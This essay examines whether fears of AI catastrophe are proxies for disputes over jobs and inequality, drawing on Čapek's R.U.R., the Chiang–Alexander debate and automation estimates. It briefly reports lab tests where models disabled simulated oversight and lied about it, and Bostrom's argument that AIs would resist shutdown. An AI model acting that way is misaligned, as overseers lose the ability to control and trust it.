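# When AI risk narratives are proxies for labor and inequality disputes

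## Two disputes about AI and how one can stand in for the other

Two concerns recur in public argument about artificial intelligence (AI). The catastrophe concern is that advanced AI could kill very many people, end humanity or permanently escape human control. The economic concern is that AI will destroy jobs, lower pay or concentrate wealth and power in the hands of its owners. Polls show that both are widespread. Commentators often claim that one is really about the other, for example that people who talk about extinction are afraid for their livelihoods, or that campaigners who talk about layoffs have extinction in mind. Evidence can support or undermine these claims because they are about people and their reasons, but it is easy to misread without a clear idea of what each concern involves.

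### The catastrophe concern

Most versions of the catastrophe concern involve a loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need abilities such as hiding their behavior from monitors and carrying out long plans. They would also need a tendency to use those abilities against human wishes, either because someone told them to or because training gave them goals nobody intended. And someone would have to deploy them where they could do serious damage, for instance with access to power grids or cloud computing.

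Researchers have seen parts of this in the laboratory, where some models told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. On evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not cause a loss of control and found experts divided over whether future ones could. Some experts think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

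AI researchers and a handful of nonprofits voice this concern most often. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety gathered signatures for a statement on extinction in 2023, called in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* for a worldwide effort on the scale of the one against nuclear war. Others have since joined them. In October 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), supporters included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

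The remedies target the AI systems themselves. Researchers work on detecting unintended goals and limiting what a system may access. People who doubt that this work will be ready in time want AI development halted. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares manifestos from three groups, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established organization devoted to extinction risk. The institute wants governments to jointly stop or strictly regulate AI development, and to build an "off switch" before they need one.

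### The economic concern

The economic concern applies even to AI that does exactly what its owners want. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could perform or assist with the tasks in around 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. Whether people lose work as a result depends on demand. A firm whose staff become more productive may keep them all and sell more, or it may sell the same amount and employ fewer people. Some economists therefore expect modest effects overall, while others argue that wages and employment would fall substantially if AI came to outperform people at nearly everything. Even without mass unemployment, earnings could shift from workers to the shareholders of firms that build or use AI.

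Workers and unions have an obvious reason to raise this, but so do some employers. Computer Weekly reported that Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan, warned at the 2026 World Economic Forum of "civil unrest" unless governments and companies soften the effect on job markets. Proposed remedies include a slower rollout that gives workers time to adapt, AI designed to create new tasks for people, and retraining, though the evidence for retraining is mixed. Others want to change who makes decisions about AI. In Oldenburg and Papyshev's comparison, the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies harms AI already causes, asks for a redistribution of resources and for communities' right to refuse a harmful system.

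The remedy people demand is a clue to which harm they have in mind. A guaranteed income could help a translator whose rates have halved, but it would do nothing about an AI system that nobody can shut down. An off switch is meant for that second problem and would not help the translator.

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe a familiar stereotype: an "Ethics" camp that cares about bias, inequality and the mistreatment of workers, and an opposing "Alignment" camp that cares about extinction. They argue that many people fit neither description, and that the supposed camps share a good deal, including distrust of technology companies and support for many of the same policies. But they identify one root disagreement, over how likely uncontrollable AI is.

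### Proxy, competition, merger and independence

A concern is a proxy when people voice it in place of another concern that better explains why they hold it or what they want done. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang makes a proxy claim when he says that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism. TechRadar's *Forget AI ending humanity* is more ambiguous. According to its headline, what people are "really worried about" is losing their jobs. That could mean that people who voice a fear of extinction are in fact worried about their jobs, which would make the fear of extinction a proxy. It could also mean only that more people worry about jobs than about extinction, which implies nothing about hidden reasons.

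Either dispute can stand in for the other. A copywriter who has lost her clients might talk about the fate of humanity because it seems more dignified or persuasive. A campaigner worried about extinction might talk about layoffs because voters listen to that. The campaigner chooses his proxy strategically, but the copywriter may be using hers sincerely, without noticing it. The philosopher Klement (2002) observes in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that the causes of most beliefs are opaque even to the people who hold them. A movement can contain both kinds of proxy if its leaders pick a message for effect and its members come to believe it.

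Two concerns compete when one gains attention, money or lawmaking time at the other's expense. This is a claim about effects. Albergotti (2026) makes it in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, where he argues that blind belief in warnings of extinction means missing real risks such as economic destabilization. Richard Seymour makes it too, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), but he adds a claim about motive, that AI insiders who talk of extinction are advertising the importance of their own work. The two claims need separate evidence because a warning's sincerity doesn't determine whether it crowds out other subjects.

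In a merger, the same people press both concerns in one argument, campaign or bill. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* names "human economic obsolescence" and "potential human extinction" in a single sentence, and the institute's press release lists economic displacement first. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* is a merger from the left. It argues against letting private companies hold so much power over the future, whether or not that leads to extinction.

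The remaining possibility is that the two concerns are independent. People may hold one without the other, or hold both for separate reasons, as someone can fear both burglary and cancer. This is the natural starting assumption, so anyone who claims that one concern is a proxy for the other has to show that they are not independent.

These relations can overlap. A campaign that combines both disputes may include people who use one as a proxy for the other, and it may still compete with other campaigns for a legislature's time.

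### Four tests for a proxy

A concern should rise and fall with news about its own subject. If fear of extinction climbs after a wave of layoffs but stays flat after a report that a model evaded its monitors, then jobs are probably driving it. But much AI news bears on both subjects. Bengio and colleagues trace both the disagreement about loss of control and the disagreement among economists partly to differing views of what AI will be able to do. A striking new model therefore gives a reasonable person grounds to raise both worries, so only news that bears on one of them can help show whether it is standing in for the other.

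If fear of extinction is a disguised fear for one's livelihood, it should be highest among people whose livelihoods are in danger. These may include freelance writers, translators, and young people entering occupations where AI can do much of the work. A plumber and a copywriter face the same risk of extinction, so a large difference in how much they fear it needs explaining. The difference might arise because the copywriter has probably seen more of what AI can do, so a fair comparison would match people on how much they use it.

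The test is much weaker in the other direction, since nearly everyone is equally exposed to human extinction. Bristow and colleagues record the accusation that elites fixate on extinction because it is the one harm from AI that would reach them too. If so, concern about catastrophe should be strongest among people with the least reason to fear for their jobs. This accusation and the theory that concern about catastrophe is disguised worry about livelihoods cannot both be true of the same group.

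One way to tell whether a dispute about AI stands in for another is to ask whether settling the other would end the demand. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) ask a similar question within single debates in *Why They Disagree*. They used language models to break down arguments about AI from guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They call a disagreement "derivative" if it would disappear once the speakers resolved another one, and "root" if it would not. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy disagree about whether superintelligence would arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and four of their other disagreements derive from that one.

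A proxy claim treats the demand about extinction as derived from the dispute about work. The podcast arguments give this claim little support. On extinction, speakers divided mainly over whether designers can foresee and control what they build. On jobs, they divided over whether new work will replace the old as it has in the past. Forecasts made up 47.8% of the root disagreements about jobs and 25.7% of those about extinction. The two debates seem to involve different questions, but this is only modest evidence that they are independent. The guests were largely experts, and Koçak and colleagues stress that what speakers say need not match their private reasoning, which is where a sincere proxy would be found.

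The wording of a demand can also help show whether it is about safety or jobs. The Future of Life Institute wants its ban on superintelligence to last until there is scientific consensus that it can be built "safely and controllably" and strong public support for building it. A generous settlement on jobs might win the public support but could not supply the scientific consensus, so the demand as written would still stand, even if some signatories lost interest.

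One test is whether the same actors switch between the two concerns when their audience changes. An organization that warns union members about layoffs and defense officials about rogue AI may be using one subject to advance the other. It may also hold both concerns and lead with the one its listeners know about. Its requests are better evidence than its opening topic. If it asks every audience for the same thing, that request shows which concern takes priority. This test detects only strategic proxies, because people who haven't noticed that they are substituting one concern for the other have no reason to do it differently for different audiences.

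### An invented case

Suppose Ana and Ben, both translators, sign a petition to stop the training of more powerful AI on the grounds that it could end humanity. Both also complain about their pay.

In March their agency cuts its rates by a third. Ana starts posting about extinction every day, while Ben posts about rates. In June an AI company discloses that one of its models disabled a monitoring system. Ben writes to his representative about it, and Ana barely notices. In September the agency restores the old rates and guarantees them for ten years. Ana stops going to the petition's meetings. Ben is pleased about the money but still attends.

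Ana's worry about extinction was a proxy for her worry about pay, while Ben has both worries independently. If someone had interviewed them in February, their answers might have been identical. A pollster who found that the two worries go together could have cited both Ana and Ben as evidence for either explanation.

The other two tests add less here. The exposure test cannot separate two people in the same trade, though it could show which of them is typical. If most of the petition's supporters were translators and illustrators, Ana would seem typical, and if nurses and plumbers had signed just as readily, Ben would. The audience test would probably miss Ana, because she believed what she said and said it to everyone.

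### Why a hidden motive does not refute a belief

Ana's case does not show that AI is safe. Concluding that it does would be an example of the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether a claim is true by where it came from. Klement's example is a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that her constituents would not otherwise elect her. Her motive does not make the position wrong. If she had instead lost campaign funds by taking it, people might admire her, but that would not make it right either. Likewise, a researcher who gives up a well-paid job to warn about AI does not make the warning true by doing so.

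A belief formed in a bad way can still be true. Klement points out that a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right half the time. One can infer that a belief is false from its origin only if the source is wrong more often than it is right. In Ana's case, one would have to show that people anxious about their pay are usually wrong about whether engineers can control AI, and it is hard to see why they would be.

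Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, comes close to the fallacy in its pure form: "It is not coming. Everyone selling you that story is selling you something." Even if the second sentence is true, it doesn't support the first. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues more carefully that warnings of extinction can double as advertising, which leaves open the possibility that they are correct. The same reasoning applies to the economic concern. If a union exaggerates job losses to recruit members, jobs may still be at risk.

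The origins of a belief do matter when someone offers the belief itself as evidence. Someone might argue, for example, that thousands of informed people fear extinction, and that the best explanation is that they have noticed a real danger. Klement accepts this form of argument as legitimate, but it is equally legitimate to reply with a better explanation of their fear. The superintelligence statement has more than 71,000 signatures. If most of the signers were like Ana, the signatures would be strong evidence of anxiety over work but very little evidence about the chance of extinction. The argument from the signatures would then fail, though the size of the danger would not change.

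Most people cannot check the technical arguments themselves, so the source matters more to them. *The Genetic Fallacy*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, compares this to taking advice from the chess computer Deep Blue. People who cannot evaluate the position trust the move because they know how the program searches for it. A motive unrelated to the evidence weakens that trust. Someone who learns that her adviser had a stake in the answer loses a reason to believe him and is as uncertain as she was before she asked.

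## Reading the revolt of the machines as a story about workers and owners

The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a play he wrote in 1920. A company manufactures artificial workers and sells them to the world's factories and armies, and the workers eventually exterminate their makers. Because the plot includes both mass unemployment and human extinction, critics could read it as a warning about runaway technology or as a story about labor, and many read it as a story about labor. Almost a century later, Ted Chiang interpreted the fear of superintelligent AI in a similar way, but he saw the machine as the employer rather than the worker, as Čapek's critics had.

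### The play

Čapek's Robots are made of flesh rather than metal. The factory mixes them in vats from a substitute for living matter and leaves out whatever would add to their price, such as the capacity to enjoy anything. Harry Domin, the general manager, explains that the best worker is the cheapest one. A Robot costs $150, does the work of two and a half men, and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run, including food. When Alquist, the company's builder, remarks that every worker in the world will be unemployed, Domin agrees and promises that within ten years goods will be almost free and nobody will need to work.

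Ten years later, American workmen have smashed Robots, and people have armed the Robots against the workmen. Governments have bought Robots as soldiers and fought wars with them. Human births have stopped. Universities petition for limits on production, but the company's shareholders refuse. Dr. Gall, a company scientist, has secretly made a few hundred Robots more human because Domin's wife, Helena, asked him to. One of these, Radius, tells her that he wants no master and wants to be master over people. The Robots form an international organization and issue a manifesto ordering all Robots to kill mankind, preserve the factories and railways, and return to work. They spare Alquist because he works with his hands.

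As the Robots surround the building, the managers argue about whose fault it is. Gall blames his own alterations. Alquist blames the shareholders' dividends. Busman, the business manager, calculates that Gall altered only one Robot in a million, and blames the number of Robots instead. He says demand controls the output, so no manager chose that number. People still point to technical faults, greed and market competition to explain how AI could go wrong.

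Čapek's comments do not settle which he had in mind. Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, quotes him expressing a fear of losing control when he told London's Saturday Review that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands." But when George Bernard Shaw, G. K. Chesterton and others discussed the play in London, Čapek complained that critics paid the Robots too much attention. Seton Hill University's *RUR*, a guide to the play, quotes his reply that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots." The two remarks are compatible if he was worried about the effect of industry on people, which is how Jordan reads the play.

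### From rebel worker to job-taking machine

In *Why Do Robots Rebel?*, the labor historian Tobias Higbie (2012) used reviews, letters to editors, union speeches, cartoons, costumes and advertisements to trace what the Robot meant to people over the next two decades. The play opened in New York in October 1922 and ran for more than 180 performances. The Russian Revolution and a worldwide wave of strikes were fresh in memory, and reviewers openly connected them to the play. John Corbin of the New York Times wrote that the true enemy of civilization was not the machine but "the mechanized human being." A reviewer in the Forum wondered what an American playwright might do if he frankly replaced the Robots with "the Reds." William Perlman, a Times reader in Brooklyn, thought the play was an attack on philanthropy. He argued that employers tell a worker not to think, while reformers build him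 libraries that give him just enough knowledge to be dangerous.

Labor writers also saw the Robots as workers, but sympathized with them. Rosa Knuuti, writing for the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, explained that the "people" the Robots kill are the ruling class. A writer in the electrical workers' union journal wrote that the Robots "rebelled, formed a union, took over the world" and ran it for themselves. A reviewer for the magazine Labor Age found the play effective as a warning to capitalism but weak on how workers would rule once they had won.

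In the later 1920s, people began to apply the word "robot" to machines. Victor Olander of the Illinois State Federation of Labor illustrates the transition in his convention speeches, which drew on the play. He started from the jobs that machines were destroying, but he still used "robots" to mean people, specifically the unskilled workers who drifted from factory to factory and whom the unions had neglected to organize. He also pointed out that a human worker is expensive to produce, requiring a marriage, a birth and years of schooling. He argued that employers who paid bare survival wages were avoiding that cost and so treating people as Robots.

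In 1927 the New York Times called Televox, a voice-activated remote switch made by Westinghouse, "Electrical Man." Costumes changed as well. New York's Robots of 1922 wore black trousers and gray tops, but those of 1929 wore riveted helmets, and the BBC's television Robots of 1938 wore metallic helmets and shoulder pads. In 1931 the American Federation of Musicians paid for advertisements condemning "the Robot," its term for recorded music in movie theaters. In 1933 a New York Times writer noted that the story had once symbolized men reduced to machines, but that "robot" now meant machines raised almost to human level.

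Higbie attributes the change mainly to growing alarm about automation, especially during the mass unemployment of the 1930s. He also points to labor writers, who had argued against the picture of workers as a mindless mob, and to the power of business to shape how people imagined industry.

The reviews are Higbie's strongest evidence, because the reviewers name the Reds and the proletariat outright. His explanation of the later shift is less secure. Televox appeared before the Depression, so robots may have turned to metal partly because engineers were exhibiting metal ones, and Higbie himself partly attributes the change to new remote-control devices. Unemployment was also in the play from the start, so the shift was one of emphasis. Higbie said in Michigan Public's *A play about the revolt of human workers* (2025) that most audiences understood the Robots as a reference to human workers,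 but reviews and union journals are only indirect evidence of what ordinary playgoers thought.

An allegory is different from a proxy. Nobody could build a Robot in 1922, so nobody in the theater had to decide whether Robots were dangerous. Corbin was afraid of workers and used Robots to talk about them, whereas Ana, the translator in the invented case, sincerely believed that AI might end humanity. To show that a fear of machines is a disguised fear about the economy, a critic has to find people who sincerely fear the machines, and Chiang thought he had found them in Silicon Valley.

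### Chiang's argument

In 2017 Elon Musk warned that an AI told to pick strawberries might destroy civilization to make room for strawberry fields. Most people find this absurd, wrote Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, so why do a surprising number of technologists take it seriously? His answer can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. In the feared scenario, an AI pursues one goal at any cost, is oblivious to the harm it does and accepts no outside control.
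2. Nothing about superintelligence requires this. The notion is so poorly defined that one could equally well imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time on theorems no human can follow.
3. Technology companies really do behave this way. They want exponential growth and a monopoly, they call the damage "disruption," and they operate on an almost unregulated internet.
4. The technologists who voice the fear are used to such companies, and some of them adopted the same attitude to build their own.
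5. Therefore what they are picturing is unchecked capitalism, which they have unconsciously projected onto a machine.

Chiang gives the example of Uber, which wanted more drivers with new cars. It persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings. The company presented this as disrupting the auto loan industry, but Chiang says everyone else recognized it as predatory lending.

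Chiang treats fear of AI as a proxy but concludes that it is "probably genuine." He rejects the more cynical theory that technology companies spread this fear to distract people from what they do with users' data. If that were true, he says, Mark Zuckerberg ought to be issuing the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was complacent about AI. That complacency is also a problem for Chiang's own theory. If leading a ruthless company makes people imagine a ruthless AI, the head of Facebook, one of the three companies whose power worried Chiang most, should have been among the most frightened.

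Chiang also argues that an AI clever enough to solve problems that no human can should be able to step back and ask whether covering the planet in strawberries is a good idea. He calls this ability "insight." He says corporations lack it, even though the people who run them presumably have it, because capitalism does not reward those people for using it.

Chiang's better-known remark comes from a 2021 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein. According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Klein asked whether people should fear superintelligent, self-replicating AI. Chiang answered about technology in general, saying that most fears about it are best understood as fears of "how capitalism will use technology against us."

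Chiang's two statements concern different people, though they are often treated as one theory. The 2017 statement is about billionaires who fear a competitor as ruthless as themselves, while the 2021 statement is about everyone a company might use technology against. If the first is right, fear of AI should be strongest among founders and investors, whereas the second implies that it should be strongest among people whose employers could replace them or push down their pay. Evidence for one therefore doesn't support the other, and anyone who quotes Chiang should specify which statement they mean.

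### Alexander's reply

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered the 2017 essay in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He accepts that corporations resemble the AI of the doomsday scenarios, and argues that this is because both are optimization processes, which push relentlessly toward some goal. Evolution does the same for reproductive fitness, and politics for electability. Such a process can contain all the knowledge it needs about human values without using it. Facebook's employees know that offline friendships matter, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander expects that a superintelligence would similarly know about human values but have no incentive to act on them.

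Chiang's description of corporations undercuts his argument about insight. He expects a sufficiently intelligent machine to notice that its goal is foolish and stop, but he describes intelligent people in corporations who can see the harm and carry on. If machines behave the same way, their intelligence won't stop them from doing harm.

Alexander's main objection is that an analogy with one thing is not evidence against the existence of another. People call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, but no astronomer would cite this in a debate about whether black holes exist. He thinks Chiang's case is worse because the likeness between corporations and AI is in how they work, not just in the words used to describe them. A fusion power plant would resemble a star, but it would be bizarre to conclude that nobody will ever build one. If anything, the star is a reason to think fusion power is possible.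 Similarly, if corporations already show that a powerful process can disregard human welfare, a machine that does so is more plausible.

Alexander also distrusts the diagnosis of projection. In his psychiatric practice he avoids it unless he knows a patient very well, because amateurs use it to explain away real complaints. For example, a woman says that her husband hates their children, and an amateur therapist suggests that she unconsciously hates them herself, when in fact the husband is abusing them. Resemblances between a belief and the believer's life are also too easy to find, even when the belief is true, as it is with nuclear chain reactions. Alexander's parody suggests that physicists believed in these because they were living in a chain reaction themselves. A discovery led to a letter to President Roosevelt, the letter to a weapons project, and the project to the destruction of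 two cities.

Lastly, Alexander disputes the idea that the worry about superintelligence came from Silicon Valley tycoons. He traces it to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, and says that the physicist Stephen Hawking and the philosopher David Chalmers endorsed it before the tycoons did. He argues that blaming it on Silicon Valley is like dismissing global warming because Hollywood celebrities campaign about it and some awful things happen in Hollywood.

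The scenario's origin in Oxford only partly answers Chiang. He asked why technologists find it believable, and an idea from elsewhere can still catch on in California because it suits the people there. But the scenario also persuaded Hawking and Chalmers, who weren't running start-ups, so the habits of founders can't fully explain its appeal.

### What Chiang's defenders can save

The best rejoinder came from komponisto, a commenter on Alexander's post, who read Chiang as writing about capitalism all along and arguing that it is dangerous for the same reasons that billionaires think AI is dangerous. That could only be an argument for the safety of AI if capitalism were safe, and Chiang believes the opposite. If komponisto is right, Alexander refuted a claim that Chiang never made. Another commenter, yodelyak, joined the two concerns instead of treating one as a proxy for the other. Companies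 devoted to making money, yodelyak argued, are the most likely to build a dangerous AI, so a less ruthless economy would reduce both risks.

The rejoinder fits most of the essay, but in places Chiang also makes claims about AI itself. He writes that advances in AI do not make him worry about a superintelligence, that nobody needs to worry about Google's DeepMind research division, and that the imagined AI is a "boogeyman." These claims need support from facts about AI. A third reader, Sniffnoy, noticed that the essay offers one argument of the right kind, which is that superintelligence could take almost any form with equal justification.

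Other readers replied under the same post that even if a superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, this doesn't suggest that most of them would be safe to live with. A harmless theorem-prover in one laboratory would not stop another laboratory from building a dangerous machine. The theorem-prover might not be harmless either, since it could prove more theorems by converting everything nearby, including people, into computing machinery. So even if Chiang is right that the notion of superintelligence is vague, that is a reason to be uncertain about the danger rather than reassured.

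The science fiction writer Charles Stross calls corporations "slow AI" and uses their history to predict what computer-based AI will do. *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* (Mishra, 2025) summarizes his view of them as black boxes with a single directive, to maximize shareholder value. Anyone who accepts this comparison has reason to take loss of control over AI more seriously, because companies have often escaped or captured their regulators.

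Another problem with treating capitalism as the real object of the fear is that corporations are not the only relentless optimizers. Alexander's examples include evolution and elections, and another commenter, Nornagest, said that it takes a lot of motivated reasoning to single out corporations. A secret police force or a planned economy can also pursue a target with no regard for the people in its way. The strawberry story may frighten people because they fear single-minded power of any kind, and companies may simply be the example that Californians know best.

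### From appeal to evidence

Higbie and Chiang make similar claims on very different evidence. Higbie cites reviewers who explained what the Robots meant to them, while Chiang relies on a resemblance between the AI that founders fear and the way their own firms behave. He quotes no founder who makes that connection. Better evidence would come from checking whether the most aggressive founders are also the most afraid, or whether researchers at universities and in state laboratories imagine a different kind of dangerous machine.

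In *R.U.R.*, Čapek imagined manufactured beings wiping out humanity decades before Silicon Valley existed, so that image did not originate with start-ups, although he too put a company with shareholders behind the disaster. But his Robot Radius resents taking orders and wants to give them, as a rebellious worker might, while the strawberry-picking AI resents nobody and destroys people as a side effect. The labor allegory therefore fits *R.U.R.* well but explains little about the modern scenario, which is presumably why Chiang compared the machine to the firm.

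These comparisons are not evidence about whether AI is dangerous, and treating them as if they were would be the genetic fallacy. At most, they weaken a belief based on imagination alone, such as one held only because Musk's strawberry story feels familiar. The laboratory tests in which some models switched off simulated oversight are a different kind of evidence. Their meaning is open to dispute, but the psychology of technology founders is irrelevant to it.

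## The 2010s debates on automation and superintelligence

Researchers at Oxford wrote founding texts on both automation and superintelligence within about a year of each other. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that computers could take over about 47% of American jobs. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued that a machine much cleverer than people might wipe them out.

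The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne knew Bostrom. They drew on a workshop co-hosted by a research program he directed, and they thanked him and several of his colleagues for suggestions. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute put a copy of their paper on its website. But Frey and Osborne wrote almost nothing about catastrophe in it. They mentioned the idea of copying a human brain into a computer, citing work by Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg, and remarked only that the effect on employment would be vast.

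### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Frey and Osborne started with O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks and skills in each occupation, and had usable data on 702 occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose 70 they felt sure about and labeled each 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do the whole job and 0 if it could not. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), they labeled 37 of the 70 as automatable.

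To extend these labels to the other 632 occupations, they picked nine O\*NET variables for abilities that machines lacked, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. A statistical model learned from the 70 labeled jobs how the nine variables, *x*, relate to a score, *f(x)*, and converted the score into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x)))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of about 0.85 gives 70%. Frey and Osborne called every occupation above 70% "high risk". These occupations made up 47% of US employment, while medium-risk occupations made up 19% and low-risk ones 33%.

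They checked the model by training it on half of the labeled jobs and predicting the labels of the other half, and it did well. But this shows only that the model could reproduce the experts' opinions. If the experts were wrong about what computers could do, the model would repeat their mistakes. Some of its results also look odd, such as the 96% probability of automation for compensation and benefits managers, which *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (2016) singles out.

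Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of jobs could technically be automated over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two." They did not predict that those jobs would disappear, and they left out wages, regulation and any new jobs. Newspapers reported the estimate less carefully. Khaleej Times describes a headline announcing that the rich and their robots were about to make half the world's jobs disappear. Fortune (2023) traces much of the later fear about AI's effects on society to this one number.

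### Why another study found 9%

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, and that people with the same job title often do different things. For example, Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but only 24% of these clerks work with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, the figures were 92% and 4%.

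Arntz and colleagues therefore used a survey that asked individual workers about the tasks they did at work. It recorded occupations only in broad groups, so each American worker matched several of Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities. They assigned all the matching probabilities to each worker, estimated how the probability varied with the worker's tasks, education and other characteristics, and gave more weight to the matches that fitted best. They repeated this until the weights stopped changing. Only 9% of US workers had an estimated probability of 70% or more.

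The 47% and 9% figures depend on the same 70 labels, even though the gap between them looks like a dispute about what machines can do. Frey and Osborne's risk estimates for jobs cluster near 0% and 100%. When Arntz and colleagues allowed for differences between workers, many estimates moved toward the middle and fell below the 70% threshold for high risk. The 9% therefore excludes a worker with a 65% risk, which is still substantial.

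Frey and Osborne replied in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023) that counting tasks is also flawed. Lamplighters lost their jobs because engineers changed how streets were lit, although nobody ever built a robot that could carry a ladder and climb a lamppost. A count of automatable tasks would have shown that their jobs were safe.

### What happened to the jobs

In 2018 researchers at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, estimated that 14% of jobs were at high risk of automation. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) compares that estimate with employment from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by 6% in the riskier half of occupations and by 18% in the safer half, so ranking occupations by risk was informative, even though mass unemployment never came. Countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower employment growth.

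In a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel examined 28 occupations that writers on automation had cited as especially vulnerable and found no general tendency toward rapid job loss between 2008 and 2018. The occupations that did lose more than 45% of their jobs between 1999 and 2018 shed 4.4 million in total, only 3.8% of all the jobs that existed in 1999.

One of the failed forecasts came from Geoffrey Hinton, who later warned prominently of AI catastrophe. In 2016 he compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff "but hasn't yet looked down," according to the NZ Herald. He predicted that algorithms would read scans better than people within five years, or perhaps ten. The number of American radiologists treating patients rose from 28,444 in 2000 to 36,493 in 2016 and 37,068 in 2019. Hinton had overlooked how much radiologists do besides reading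 scans. His mistake is a reason to be careful with his timetables, but it has little bearing on whether people can control a superintelligent machine.

Handel's figures predate chatbots that write well, which changed researchers' view of which jobs are most exposed. Frey and Osborne had found the highest risk in low-paid jobs that required little education, and had classed journalists, scientists and software engineers as safe. Later researchers who estimated exposure to language models found it highest in well-paid jobs that require a degree, according to *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026). In their 2023 paper, Frey and Osborne still expected original work and personal relationships to resist automation. They also suspected that language models were close to their limits, but later models have gone far beyond those limits.

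Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate was a poor guide to how quickly jobs would go, and their list of safe occupations has aged badly too. The 9% estimate shares the second problem because Arntz and colleagues reused the original judgments about what is hard for computers.

### From Bostrom's book to Musk's warning

Bostrom's argument does not depend on any forecast about jobs. He suggested that an AI good enough at designing AI could improve itself, perhaps very quickly. He did not expect high intelligence to guarantee decent goals, and he argued that nearly any goal would give a system reasons to gather resources and prevent people from switching it off. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips might therefore behave well while it was weak, then turn on people once they could no longer stop it. Bostrom wanted researchers to solve this "control problem" before anyone built such a machine.

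In a chapter on a world with many advanced AIs, Bostrom compared workers to horses, whose number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. If machines could do everything more cheaply than people, wages might fall below what people need to live. Owners of capital could become very rich, and everyone else would depend on charity or redistribution. He saw this as a separate danger that could arise even if the machines stayed under control.

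In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial." Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed it. The letter does not mention extinction. The list of research priorities that accompanied it starts with AI's economic impact, cites Frey and Osborne on which jobs might go first, and includes the question of how policy could help those who lose out. It addresses the long-term problem of controlling very capable systems only later. The two documents were an early attempt to combine these concerns, but a loose one, since the signatories could agree on more research without agreeing on which danger worried them. Musk gave the institute $10 million to fund the work.

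In July 2017, Elon Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization." He wanted a regulator in place before a disaster, because he thought people would otherwise not react until they saw robots killing people in the street. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, was surprised that a businessman wanted regulation before anyone knew what it would address. Musk also told the governors that robots would be able to do everything better than people and that transport jobs would be among the first to go. He proposed the regulator to prevent catastrophe, but admitted that he did not know what to do about jobs.

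In the 2010s, warnings about automation and warnings about superintelligence shared authors, institutions and some prominent supporters, but had few remedies in common. It is harder to establish how far they shared a wider audience. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes published since 2011 and found that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, was almost absent from them.

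### What Washington took up

The Obama White House addressed automation and superintelligence mainly in separate reports. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2016), a council of science officials discussed safety, fairness and regulation. The council agreed with most industry experts that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that worries about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy." It thought the best way to prepare was to fix the security and safety problems of existing systems.

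Two months later, in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, White House economists quoted both the 9% and the 47% estimates. Using Frey and Osborne's probabilities, they calculated that automation would put pressure on 83% of jobs paying less than $20 an hour, but only 4% of those paying more than $40. They recommended better education, more training, stronger unemployment insurance and more bargaining power for workers. The White House thus gave economic concerns their own report and policy program, while it gave catastrophe a few paragraphs and a reason to wait. That reason was about timing, and nothing in it suggests that concern about jobs had displaced concern about catastrophe.

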